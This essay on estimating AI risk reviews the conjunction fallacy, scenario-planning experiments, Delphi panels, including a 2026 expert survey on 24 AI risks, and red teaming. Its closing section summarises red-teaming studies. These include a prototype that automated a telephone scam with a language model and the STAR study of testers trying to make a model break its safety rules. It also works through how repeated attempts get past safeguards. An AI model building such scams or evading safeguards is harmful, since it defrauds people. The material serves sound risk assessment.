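Each step is likely to succeed, but the plan as a whole will probably fail. Its chance of success also depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. With six steps, the plan works 12% of the time at 70% per step and 53% of the time at 90% per step.

It is easy to forget that each step's probability should assume all the earlier steps have succeeded. A gang that has already fooled the switchboard is probably competent, so its later steps should get higher probabilities than an average gang's. Someone who judges each step in isolation and multiplies the results will get a total that is too low. This matters for AI because some well-known estimates multiply the probabilities of successive steps. In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave six steps probabilities between 40% and 95%, which multiplied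 to a chance of about 5% that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

### Many routes to the same harm

A harm can be likely even if one scenario leading to it is unlikely, because other chains of events can cause the same harm. Suppose that criminals could use AI to steal drugs from the hospital in ten ways, each with a 5% chance of happening in the next three years. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If no two can happen together, it is 50%. If all ten depend on one weakness, so that they happen together or not at all, it is 5%. A critic who shows that the cloned-voice scenario has a 5% chance has therefore not shown that theft from the hospital is unlikely.

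Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, warned that judging probability by scenarios favours outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A ministry could overestimate its own defences in this way. If a hospital's safety plan needs six independent steps to go right and each has a 90% chance, the plan fails about 47% of the time, even though no single step is likely to fail.

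### A flood, a lung clot and an invasion of Poland

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. In the most famous test, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the combination.

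Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. In one study, 103 doctors ranked possible symptoms by probability. One question described a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked a common symptom together with a rare one above the rare one alone, although a combination can't be more probable than either of its parts.

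Two of the experiments were about scenarios of future events. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of several events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, averaging 2.2%. The rest estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, averaging 3.1%. That July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, did a similar exercise. Those who judged a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it a 0.14% chance. Those who judged a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension gave it a 0.47% chance.

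Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Forecasters who read only about the suspension may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland. If so, the detail reminded the other group of a real danger. Scenarios can be useful in this way if readers then raise their estimate for the general harm as well as for the specific story.

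Much of the distortion seems to come from causal links between a scenario's details. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the man over 55 was a different person from the one who had had the heart attack. They also found that adding a motive or cause tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind unprompted. Workshop organisers look for these same qualities in a scenario, so the scenarios they consider best may be the most misleading about probability.

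### Is it only a matter of wording?

Some psychologists blamed the wording of the questions. Ralph Hertwig pointed out that "and" doesn't always mean "both". For example, someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting people who are either. If participants read "bank tellers and feminists" that way, they were right to give it a higher number than "bank tellers". Others argued that people reason better about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, than about the probability of a single case.

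Hertwig and Kahneman tested both objections together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They used frequencies throughout, compared "and" with the less ambiguous "and are", and varied how many unrelated descriptions each person also had to judge. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the version with no unrelated descriptions on 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021).

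| Average estimate for 100 women like Linda | One unrelated description | None | Five | None (2021 repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers *and* feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers *and are* feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the 2001 experiments, the clearer wording removed the conjunction effect only when people had nothing else to judge. In the much larger replication, it made no difference even then, so ambiguity is a poor explanation for the Linda results. But the effect doesn't appear with every story. Both teams also described an artistic dropout called James and asked how many people like him were Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no conjunction effect for James, and the 2001 results for him varied between experiments.

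The objection about "and" could apply to the forecasters, whose question used that word to join the invasion and the suspension. It can't explain the flood result, because the students read about an earthquake "causing" a flood.

Asking for frequencies helps more when the same person judges both the event and the combination. In a percentage version of the heart attack question, 65% of students gave the combination the higher figure. Only 25% did so when Tversky and Kahneman asked "how many of the 100 participants", and 11% when the students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A facilitator could do the same by asking each person how many of 100 hospitals will suffer any AI-assisted drug theft in three years, how many will receive a call in a cloned voice, and how many will lose drugs because of such a call. This is harder for a catastrophe that could happen only once,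 because there is no group of similar cases to count.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

The forecasters in Istanbul only read about an invasion, whereas workshop participants spend hours picturing events and working out how they could happen. This can make the events seem even more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to rate the result they had imagined as more likely. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants read a patient's case history and explained how a later event in the patient's life might have happened. They then judged that event more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

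Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, judged the disease more likely to affect them, while those who struggled to picture vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, judged it less likely. How easily students could imagine the disease seems to have mattered more than whether they imagined it. If the same is true of AI, asking a panel to picture a gang on the telephone may raise its estimate, while asking it to picture a slow decline in nurses' vigilance could lower it.

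These studies show that estimates change, but not that they become less accurate. Someone who had never considered a danger may have started with an estimate that was too low. But the people in Carroll's experiment learned nothing new about the election by imagining one result rather than the other, so when the two groups' estimates differed, at least one group was wrong.

### Do several scenarios make people less sure?

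Scenario planners usually present several futures, partly so that nobody becomes too attached to one. The experiments on whether this reduces overconfidence disagree.

In 1993, Schoemaker reported two experiments on people's confidence ranges, the intervals they expect to contain the true figure. The MBA students who took part gave wider ranges after using scenarios, a sign of lower confidence. He suggested that the conjunction fallacy helps offset overconfidence, because a detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely than it should, which widens ranges that would otherwise be too narrow.

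The evidence for this is weak. The experiments had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they thought about the questions again. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, also object that some questions, such as how many medals a country would win at the next Olympics, had little to do with the students' expertise. And wider ranges aren't necessarily better calibrated.

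Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found that psychology undergraduates who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group who had read none. The students forecast matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades.

The conflict may come from the control group, or from the business students' greater familiarity with their task. The two studies also measured different things. Students can accept a wider range of possible murder rates and still feel surer of their best guess because the story gave them reasons for it. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people who saw a second, opposing scenario made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the original one, and were more confident in them. An organiser who pairs a catastrophe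 with a utopia to keep a panel balanced could therefore make its members surer of what each scenario would bring.

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or a control group. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains or as losses. For example, a ministry with this bias might approve software that "catches 90% of dosing errors" but reject the same software if told it "misses 10%". Students also rated their own decisions higher with scenario planning than with traditional planning tools, but those ratings are only opinions. Neither result shows that scenarios improve estimates of likelihood.

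### Experts who followed their scenario

The experiment that most resembles an expert workshop comes from transport planning. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied one-day workshops at three American transport bodies. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics. A few days beforehand, they answered questions about whether the host body should make certain investments, such as new roads or rail lines, over the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of employer types in each group. Participants worked on their own scenario in the morning, heard about the others after lunch, and answered the same questions again after each stage.

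Phadnis and colleagues found that many judgements had changed by the end of a workshop, but overall confidence had not. At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements (69%) changed, yet average confidence was 81% both before and after. A workshop at a state transport department gave a similar result. This contradicts the findings of Schoemaker and of Kuhn and Sniezek, although Phadnis and colleagues asked how confident people were in a recommendation rather than in a numerical forecast.

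The answers after the morning session are more worrying, because experts tended to adjust their real-world advice to suit the scenario they had been given. Scenarios were assigned at random, so an assignment was no evidence about which future would happen. At the port, experts changed 62 judgements about investments that their group had found useful in its scenario, and 39 of these (63%) became more favourable. Of 70 changed judgements about investments that had seemed wasteful in the scenario, 48 (69%) became less favourable. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% overall.

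Some of this may reflect the experts' wish to be consistent rather than persuasion. Phadnis and colleagues classed an investment as useful or wasteful from votes that the same experts had cast that morning, and people may not like to contradict a vote they have just explained to colleagues. The 404 judgements in this comparison are not independent, because they came from a few dozen people at most, who each assessed up to 15 investments. The study also had no group that discussed the investments without scenarios, so we can't tell how much a day of conversation alone would have changed the judgements.

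An AI panel could be affected in the same way. If a ministry gives half its advisers a scenario with runaway AI progress and the other half a scenario in which progress stalls, the two groups may recommend different spending even if they agreed beforehand. The ministry should collect recommendations only after all the advisers have seen every scenario.

At the third workshop, experts chose between rigid and flexible ways of investing. Before the workshop, 65% of their recommendations were for the least flexible option, a commitment to specific projects. After they had seen several scenarios, that share fell to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This result is more encouraging because a planner can sensibly keep options open without knowing which future is most likely.

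### How little anyone has tested

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by researchers at the think tank RAND, covered 52 pieces of research and found little compelling evidence for the large claims about scenarios. Only one study had measured whether organisations that used scenarios performed better. It found that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in British water supply and IT consulting. But successful companies can more easily afford scenario planning, so the success may have come first. The review also describes a comparison of 20 studies of future threats to American national security, which all mostly extended existing concerns.

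Five years later, after an extensive search, Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, and all three used students. In 2023, Derbyshire and colleagues still described experiments as extremely rare, although practitioners had at least 23 ways of creating scenarios. Derbyshire's team had tried to repeat Schoemaker's result and failed. They count the transport workshops as further evidence against his explanation, but the workshops are a weak test of it because they didn't measure confidence ranges.

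The shortage exists partly because many management researchers distrust experiments. They argue that a laboratory removes the office politics and unexpected events that determine whether a plan works. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that no experiment can capture all of this, but point out that medicine has the same difficulty. Doctors can test a drug and social support separately, then together, even though a patient's recovery depends on much else. Researchers could likewise test one part of a scenario workshop at a time. Derbyshire and colleagues would ideally like an experiment in a real company, repeated in several others. This is hard to arrange because managers who take part in the exercise will talk to colleagues in the control group.

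*There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes more recent laboratory and field studies of how people build scenarios. Managers, executives and postgraduates first received real but one-sided views of the business environment, which could dramatically change the scenarios they went on to develop. A biased introduction can therefore affect a panel's estimates in two ways, by changing which scenarios the panel writes and by making those scenarios seem more likely.

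None of these experiments used AI scenarios, but a government could run a simple one that does before its next workshop. It would ask a random half of the participants to estimate the chance of any AI-assisted drug theft from a hospital within three years, and the other half to estimate the chance of one that uses a cloned voice. If the second figure was clearly higher, the government would know that detail was affecting its experts' estimates. It could then show everyone both questions and ask them to revise their answers.

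## What does a Delphi panel do better, and what does it miss?

One vivid story or confident speaker can sway everyone in a workshop at once. A Delphi panel can reduce this risk by keeping the experts apart. They answer the same questions privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Researchers first designed the method for long-term forecasting but now use it for many kinds of group judgement (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*).

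Suppose the health ministry asks its twelve specialists how likely it is that criminals will use AI to steal drugs from a hospital within three years. In the first round, each sends the facilitator a figure and a reason. Eleven answer between 2% and 10%. The twelfth answers 40%, because they had watched a night pharmacist accept telephone orders without calling back to check. The facilitator sends everyone the median, the range and the reasons, without names. In the second round, several people raise their figures, and the twelfth lowers theirs after reading that most hospitals now require electronic orders. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much, then reports the final median and spread.

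*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists four components of the Delphi method: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Anonymity lets a junior pharmacist contradict a professor without either knowing who the other is. Iteration lets people change their minds without losing face, or correct an answer to a question they misread. Controlled feedback gives a quiet member's reasons as much space as a talkative member's. It can also bring out facts that only one person knows, but only if the facilitator passes on the reasons. If the specialists had seen just the median, the 40% would have looked like a slip. Statistical aggregation replaces negotiation over a final figure, so the panel can finish without anyone having to give in. Because everyone works separately, nobody forgets an idea while waiting to speak.

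A Delphi panel requires a lot of written work from its experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a modified Delphi panel in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated the steps in AI-assisted attacks. A model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses had ten risk factors, each of which needed an estimate at five levels of AI capability. Each expert might have to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason, over at least two rounds that took weeks or months. The researchers reduced the work by not asking about factors whose baseline probability was 85% or more. Experts who work this way also can't build on each other's half-formed ideas, which makes Delphi better suited to rating risks than to writing scenarios.

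### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger panel of 272 experts from 37 countries, who answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. The researchers recruited them through their own database, referrals, a public sign-up form and professional networks. To qualify, people needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% came from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

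The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity only of those in which they claimed expertise. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

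| Risk | Experts in this risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI able to deceive, design weapons or spread itself) | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads to unsafe AI) | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
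| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five still had more than a 10% chance: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%. The experts considered AI users and the wider public most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

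The order of the top five risks means little because, on the five-point severity scale, three of them averaged 3.49 and the lowest averaged 3.44. Different people also rated different risks, so the ranking compares scores from 24 overlapping panels. Environmental harm ranks among the most persistent risks because of ratings by the 34 people who claimed expertise in it, and they may overrate it.

### What does 21.5% mean?

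The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. It doesn't show how close the average is to the truth or how much the experts disagreed, and they disagreed most about the worst outcomes. If half the experts had said 3% and the other half 40%, the average would be 21.5% even though nobody believed that figure. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

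The catastrophic level covers very different events: more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy. Treating the first two as equally severe implies that a life is worth $100,000, far less than American regulators assume. The researchers concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. An expert who gives a risk 20% may therefore be thinking of financial losses or of mass death, and the average doesn't show which.

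Even the financial threshold is hard to apply. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion after pilot testers called that too low, and some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. But the "severe" level still ends at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss doesn't fit any level on the scale. At the rate the FBI recorded in 2025, AI-related losses would total about $4.5 billion over five years. That is "severe", though it counts only reported losses in one country.

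The form may also have raised the estimates if experts started from equal shares, as people may have done with the car that wouldn't start. With 100 points to divide among five levels, an equal share is 20%. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance has to move far below that, and most of the averages may be too high because many experts moved only part of the way. The researchers did not test this, but they could by asking a random half of a future panel only for the chance of catastrophe.

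Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but their definition required about 800 million deaths, which could explain much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a range wide enough to include a true chance of about 2%. They also acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

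A reader also cannot combine the 18 figures as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. For example, an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped someone make would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. At 10% each, assuming independence would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The panel did not estimate a combined chance.

### Why the experts' worries didn't match their ratings

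All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% (3/24) would have picked each risk. Only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. The next most popular were power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest severity, was not among the top five.

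The largest gap between concern and severity that Saeri and colleagues point out is for overreliance on AI, which ranked 8th for concern and 20th for severity. They suggest that experts may choose risks outside their own field because they hear a lot about them, or may care about harms that the severity scale misses. The scale supports the second explanation, since its ten areas of harm include property damage, privacy and democratic norms but not loneliness, emotional dependence or the loss of skills. Overreliance would also include the nurses who stop checking the dosing software. A ministry that ranked risks by severity instead of concern would move them from the top third of its list to near the bottom.

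### A fixed list of risks

The 24 categories came from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The experts could comment on these categories, but their task was to rate them, so the study can't show which threats the literature has missed.

A Delphi panel can look for new threats if it starts with an open question. The systematic review *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure in Clinical Trials* describes this as the traditional way to begin, because it stops researchers from imposing their own views, but most of the studies it covers began with a ready-made list. Saeri's team already had 24 risks, 14 industries and seven kinds of organisation or person to assess, so it had good reason to avoid adding more.

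A list taken from the literature covers more harms than some workshops do. The 24 categories include two harms missing from University College London's list: child abuse imagery, under toxic content, and fake intimate images, under fraud and scams. But they are hard to find, since the toxic content category also includes profanity and a single rating covers everything in it. Splitting the categories would have made the results more useful, though it would also have made the questionnaire much longer.

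A Delphi survey can include a risk but fail to measure it properly, as happened with the welfare of AI systems. Experts had to rate this risk on a scale that described harm to people and institutions. Many found that confusing, and Saeri and colleagues left the ratings out of their main charts. They warn readers not to treat the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

### Is Delphi more accurate than a meeting?

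Nobody can score the panel's forecasts before 2030, so the evidence on accuracy comes from other subjects. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with two simpler methods. Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They also beat "statistical groups", in which members answer once and researchers average the answers, in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. The second comparison matters more to an organiser, because averaging private answers takes so little work. It suggests that feedback and a second attempt usually improve accuracy.

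However, a count of wins doesn't measure how large the improvement was. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. They also warn that laboratory Delphis typically differ from the original idea in participants' expertise and the feedback they receive, and they suspect that a well-run Delphi would do better. Researchers at the University of Education Schwäbisch Gmünd still consider the evidence insufficient and are testing how close panels come to a true value after three rounds.

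Bolger and colleagues studied what happens within Delphi rounds by asking 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After each answer, participants saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, two-thirds of which always contradicted their own. Participants changed, at most, just over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve.

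This is good evidence that people are reluctant to change their answers, but weaker evidence about Delphi's accuracy. On eight of the ten questions, most participants started with the right answer, but the researchers showed them a majority favoring the wrong one. In a real panel, the feedback on those questions would show a majority for the right answer, so only the few who were wrong would see that most of the group disagreed with them.

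The experiment also found no effect of group size on accuracy. The two earlier studies of this question were very small, and Bolger and colleagues calculate that a proper comparison of five-person and nine-person Delphi groups would need 840 people. Organisers who recommend a certain panel size therefore have little evidence for it. Saeri's panel of 272 experts gives a more stable average than a small panel would, but averaging can't correct an error that most of the experts share.

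### Do parallel panels agree?

Medical researchers have tested reproducibility directly, using a relative of Delphi called the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. Doctors read a summary of the evidence and rate how appropriate a procedure is for many kinds of patient. They usually meet for discussion between two rounds of private ratings. According to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, a median rating of 1 to 3 on the nine-point scale means inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 7 to 9 appropriate, provided the members don't disagree too widely.

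In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) ran three panels of nine experts on operations that restore blood flow to the heart, and three more on hysterectomy. They drew the members at random from specialists' nominations, so the panels were unusually comparable. Pairs of panels agreed on whether a heart operation was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of the scenarios. For hysterectomy, agreement ranged from 70% to 88%.

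The heart figures overstate agreement, because panels can agree often just by calling few operations inappropriate. If two panels each reject 6 of 100 scenarios and 3 of those are the same, they agree on 94% of scenarios (the 3 both rejected and the 91 neither did). Yet only 3 of the 9 scenarios rejected by either panel were rejected by both. The kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52 for inappropriate heart operations and 0.51 for inappropriate hysterectomies, but a much better 0.83 for necessary heart operations.

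When the researchers applied each panel's standards to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, so estimated overuse could be twice as high under one panel's standards as under another's. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that such ratings can help compare groups of patients but shouldn't be the only basis for deciding one person's care. By the same reasoning, a single AI panel could support the broad claim that several risks deserve attention, but not a budget that depends on their exact ranking.

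A panel's membership and format matter too. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared a panel of eye specialists with two panels from mixed specialties, one that met and one that answered by post. When applied to 1,020 real cases, the ratings from the eye specialists and from the mixed panel that met each classed 92% of operations as appropriate. The postal panel's ratings classed only 70% as appropriate and 26% as uncertain. The meeting may have resolved doubts, or confident members may have talked others out of them. The two mixed panels also had different members, so the study can't separate these explanations.

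All these panels had clinical research to read and a fixed set of scenarios to rate. The hospital and chemical hazard-analysis teams had the harder task of identifying the dangers themselves. AI panels have much less evidence about future catastrophes than these clinical panels had about their subjects, so their agreement could easily be lower. Nobody has yet run Saeri's questionnaire with a second, independently recruited panel.

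### Agreement without persuasion

Answers may converge over several rounds because the experts learn from each other, but also because people don't like to stand out. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* points out that a crowd with feedback can herd towards a wrong answer. In one experiment, participants with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes, and most moved towards a false group estimate after seeing it.

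Anonymity protects Delphi panellists from a superior's visible disapproval, but they can still feel pressure to agree with the majority. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* adds that they may still defer to authority if they can see which institutions the answers come from, or endorse whatever sounds professionally respectable. The design of the feedback can also raise agreement. *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets* describes a study in which patients and professionals agreed more after seeing each other's scores. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2015), in *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys*, found that such feedback changed neither how often people revised their ratings nor by how much. Both results can be true because feedback can change the direction of people's revisions without changing their number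 or size.

A panel can reach consensus without anyone changing their mind if enough dissenters drop out. Suppose 70 of 100 experts call a threat urgent and the organisers define consensus as 80%. If 5 of those 70 and 15 of the 30 who disagree drop out, 65 of the remaining 80 call it urgent, or 81%. According to the review of clinical trial outcomes, people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for researchers who choose such outcomes, gives examples in which 15% to 17% of participants dropped out.

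A rough calculation suggests that refusals could have skewed the results of Saeri's study far more than dropout. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The published average chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, which may have come only from those who finished. If so, and if the missing 21% would have said 5%, including them would lower the average to about 18%. But of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 (20%) completed the survey. If the other 80% would also have said 5%, the average would fall to about 8%. Many of them were probably just busy, but their views are unknown.

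It is harder to judge how much the experts influenced each other, because the paper doesn't report how far the ratings moved between rounds. Each questionnaire came with the person's earlier answers filled in, so keeping an answer took less effort than changing it. Experts also saw an AI-written summary, with the comments themselves and histograms of the ratings below it. The summary saves time, but its choice of arguments could steer everyone who reads it. The researchers have published their data, so others could check for signs of this.

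*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) concludes that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". Even a claim of consensus would be too strong for the severity ratings in Saeri's study, because the researchers set no consensus threshold for them and reported averages instead.

### What should a panel disclose?

*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) is a 35-item checklist for reporting consensus studies in medicine, with 21 items about methods. A study should explain who chose the panellists and by what criteria, how many people the organisers invited, and what evidence the panel received. It should define consensus and justify the definition, describe the feedback between rounds, and give the response rate at each step. It should also list any items the organisers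 changed or removed, say whether the organisers took part in decisions, and disclose conflicts of interest and the funder's role.

ACCORD covers reporting, so a badly designed panel can still meet it by describing itself honestly. Gattrell and colleagues did not intend it for research outside health, though *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* says it may help in related fields such as the social sciences. Most of ACCORD's items would apply to an AI workshop without change.

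The checklist's own history shows why disclosure is useful. Gattrell and colleagues invited 133 people to their Delphi panel. Of the 72 who accepted, 58 completed the first round, 54 the second and 51 the third. An item about the role of patients and the public won 76% support in the last round, short of the 80% required, but the steering committee unanimously put it back. Because this was disclosed, readers can see that the organisers, not the panel, decided to include the item.

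Saeri and colleagues disclose a good deal by this standard, including their recruitment, pilot tests and funding. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of its employees are among the paper's many authors. The definition of consensus is less clear. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, 90% of answers must fall within one point of the median. A minimum share must also fall exactly on the median, but this is given as more than 60% in the methods section and more than 50% in the supplement.

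ACCORD calls for response rates at every step and the final result, but not the ratings from each round, so a study can satisfy it without showing whether the feedback changed anyone's mind. A panel on AI risk could show this by publishing its first-round answers beside its last. In the hospital example, readers would then see that one specialist had started at 40%, and why.

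## What can red teaming and table-top exercises show that a workshop cannot?

Delphi panels and workshops collect experts' beliefs, some of which researchers can test more directly. If a panel warns that criminals will use AI to defraud people by phone, a red team can try to build such a system and see whether it works. Another kind of red teaming challenges an organisation's own plans, while a table-top exercise rehearses the response to a crisis. All three borrow from war games but start from different assumptions.

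| Activity | What the organisers take as given | What they can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an AI model | A system and, usually, the harms to look for | Whether testers can make the system cause those harms, and sometimes new ones |
| Challenging assumptions | A plan, forecast or set of scenarios | Weak evidence, faulty logic and neglected alternatives |
| Table-top exercise | A threat and the order of events | Which decisions cause difficulty, and what the decision-makers lack |

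### Red teams and red cells

The "red" in red teaming comes from a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) separates two roles that people often confuse. A red team challenges an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions. A red cell plays an adversary, or someone else with a stake in the outcome, and works out what they would do. In the hospital example, a red cell would play the gang with the cloned voice and look for the easiest pharmacy to rob. A red team would question the ministry's assumption that the main danger comes from criminals, and might point instead to the nurses who no longer check the dosing software.

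A red team could also examine published scenarios. For the Ottawa report, a team could check what evidence supports the expectation that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and which recommendations depend on that expectation. Unlike a subgroup that a facilitator appoints to disagree, this team would have had no part in writing the scenarios. It could show that an assumption has little support, but not that it is false.

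There is less evidence that such challenges improve decisions. The Ministry of Defence sees a strong argument that red teaming could have improved British analysis before the Iraq war, but nobody can test this. In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, Zenko reports that leaders accept "vulnerability probes" of their operations, such as attempted break-ins, more readily than "decision-support" red teaming, which tests the ideas behind those operations. These are impressions from talks and interviews about a book, not survey results. Majumdar and colleagues similarly complain that AI companies mostly test models they have already built. They want red teams to start earlier, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all.

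### Testing one link of a scenario

A model test usually provides evidence about only one step in a risk scenario. For example, Microsoft's red team built a prototype that combined a leading language model with speech software to see whether it could automate a telephone scam. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents the prototype as a proof of concept. The prototype supports the claim that criminals could assemble such a system from available tools, but it doesn't show how many people would pay or whether criminals would find it cheaper than their existing scams.

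In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat a model's capabilities as a source of risk, not the risk itself. Analysts first set out the steps from hazard to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the outcome is, using test results as one input. They find that published estimates for AI mostly stop at measuring capabilities.

A successful attack is also stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that the model can produce something harmful, whereas failures may only mean that the testers made too few attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, a hundred independent attempts will all fail 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but a criminal who makes a thousand will almost certainly succeed. Even if a model withstands every attack, the scenario may still be possible, because the criminal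 can switch to another model. To refute the link, testers would have to show that no model within the criminal's reach will produce the harmful output.

### Testers find what they are looking for

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked 225 people to make a language model break its safety rules, and collected 8,360 conversations. Computer-generated instructions told each tester which rule to target and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group. The researchers then sorted a sample of the conversations into twenty themes, along with samples from two exercises that had given testers more freedom, one by the AI company Anthropic and the other at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also included conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a problem. The table shows four of the themes as a share of each sample.

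| Theme | Users' complaints | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 2% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
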